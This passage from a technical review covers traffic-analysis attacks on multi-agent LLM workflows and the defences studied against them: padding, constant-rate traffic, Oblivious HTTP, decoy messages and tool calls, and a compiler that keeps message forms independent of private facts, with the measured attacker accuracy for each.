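| Constant size and fixed pace | 100% | 32% | 1.62 s |

Tor sends traffic through a chain of relays, and Nym also mixes it with other people's messages. Both are designed to hide who is communicating with whom, but they largely preserve the number, size and order of an agent's messages. They were also slower than the purpose-built shaping, which used about 4.8 times the normal bandwidth.

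The remaining 32% comes from the number and order of messages. Constant-rate traffic removed this signal too and reduced accuracy to chance, but it used about 16 times the normal bandwidth. The increase was that large partly because the workflows in the test were small. An agent that already sends large amounts of data almost continuously would need proportionally less dummy traffic.

Dangol also tested Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard in which a relay sees who sent a request but can't read it, and passes it to a gateway that can read it but doesn't see who sent it. Oblivious HTTP alone left accuracy at 65%, because it doesn't change the size or timing of messages. Padding lowered accuracy to 52%. Dummy stages were then added so that every workflow had the same number, along with fresh identifiers for each session. These lowered accuracy to 30% but increased the amount of data to about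 13 times the original.

An observer who wants to interfere with valuable workflows may be easier to stop than one who only wants to classify them. In one live test with padding, pacing and fresh identifiers, the classifier still recognised 37.5% of the workflows. But when it had to pick out one valuable type, its capture ratio was only 0.02, meaning about 18% of its picks were right, compared with 17% by chance. The defence had removed the confident predictions that such an observer needs, but left enough information for many weaker ones. In the race for a limited resource, padding the opening messages reduced the share of valuable rounds the observer won from nearly all to 53%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

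These results are stronger evidence than the tests of prompt rewriting because Dangol also trained an attacker on the protected traffic, and this did not undo the protection. However, no one seems to have repeated the measurements with long coding sessions or with many agents sharing a connection.

### Decoys and fixed message forms

Decoys can also mislead an observer about how a team of agents is organised. *Illusion* (2026) adds fake messages between agents that don't normally communicate. If a planner sends work to three agents that never contact each other, fake messages among them would make the team look more like a group of equals.

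Each fake message adds work, so the operator sets a budget. In the experiments, more fake links gave better protection, and a budget of two or three substantially weakened the attacks with moderate overhead. The defence also preserved the performance of MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software, on a programming benchmark. The attacker tried to remove the fake messages with two filters, one based on similarity and one that used a language model as a judge, but still did worse than without the defence.

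A judge of this kind presumably reads the messages, but an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic can't and would have to recognise fakes by their size and timing. The results may therefore not carry over to the network. For example, a fake message that leads to no further work might stand out.

Decoy tool calls are harder because the tool's server receives more information than an eavesdropper does. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) describes a tool-call trace that contains the server's address and the tool's name, arguments and response. Padding hides none of this from the server. A decoy would need believable arguments and would have to be harmless, which rules out an extra payment but usually allows an extra weather lookup.

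An agent can reveal private information through the form it chooses for a message, even when the message is necessary. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources agent that asks a colleague's agent to handle a case. If the human resources agent usually gives a brief reason but sends only a receipt when the employee has a visa problem, the receipt reveals the problem.

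Their solution is a compiler that builds each message in four steps:

1. It checks what the receiving agent needs and looks up which fields the policy allows for that need.
2. It takes only those fields from the sender's data.
3. It chooses the form of the message from the receiver's need and the policy, without looking at private data. It may also choose at random among several forms.
4. It checks that the message contains everything the receiver requires. If not, it sends nothing or refers the case for review.

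For a given policy and public information, the probability of each form must not depend on the private facts. Xu and colleagues prove that the message then reveals nothing beyond the allowed fields. A careless policy can still leak the secret through those fields.

In a controlled test, an attacker guessed the private fact correctly 26% of the time before seeing a message. After reading a message with the explicit fact removed, the attacker was right every time, because related details such as a renewal deadline revealed it. When a selector that knew the private fact chose the safest-looking message in each case, the attacker was still right 49% of the time. With the compiler, the attacker was right 22% of the time, no better than before seeing the message. An attacker who asked four rounds of adaptive questions also learned nothing extra.

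In a test with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, the compiler met the receiver's requirements in all 100 tasks. Sending only a receipt leaked almost as little as the compiler did but failed to meet 68% of the requirements. The compiler needs no extra model calls, though Xu and colleagues don't report how much delay or data it adds.

This defence is mainly aimed at someone who can read the messages, such as a compromised agent or a person with access to the logs. It also matters on the network, because encryption leaves a message's length visible, and in the selector test the attacker could infer something about the private fact from length alone. Equalising the lengths would not have protected against a reader, since the form still improved the guesses by about 21 percentage points after the researchers masked the case-specific words and made all messages equally long.

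The compiler doesn't control how many messages the agents send or when. An agent could apply the same principle to its workflow by making the same calls in the same order regardless of private facts. For example, a loan agent could run a fraud check on every application instead of only on suspicious ones. An observer would then learn nothing from the presence of the check, but the operator would pay for many unnecessary checks, and differences in how long they took could still reveal which applications were suspicious.
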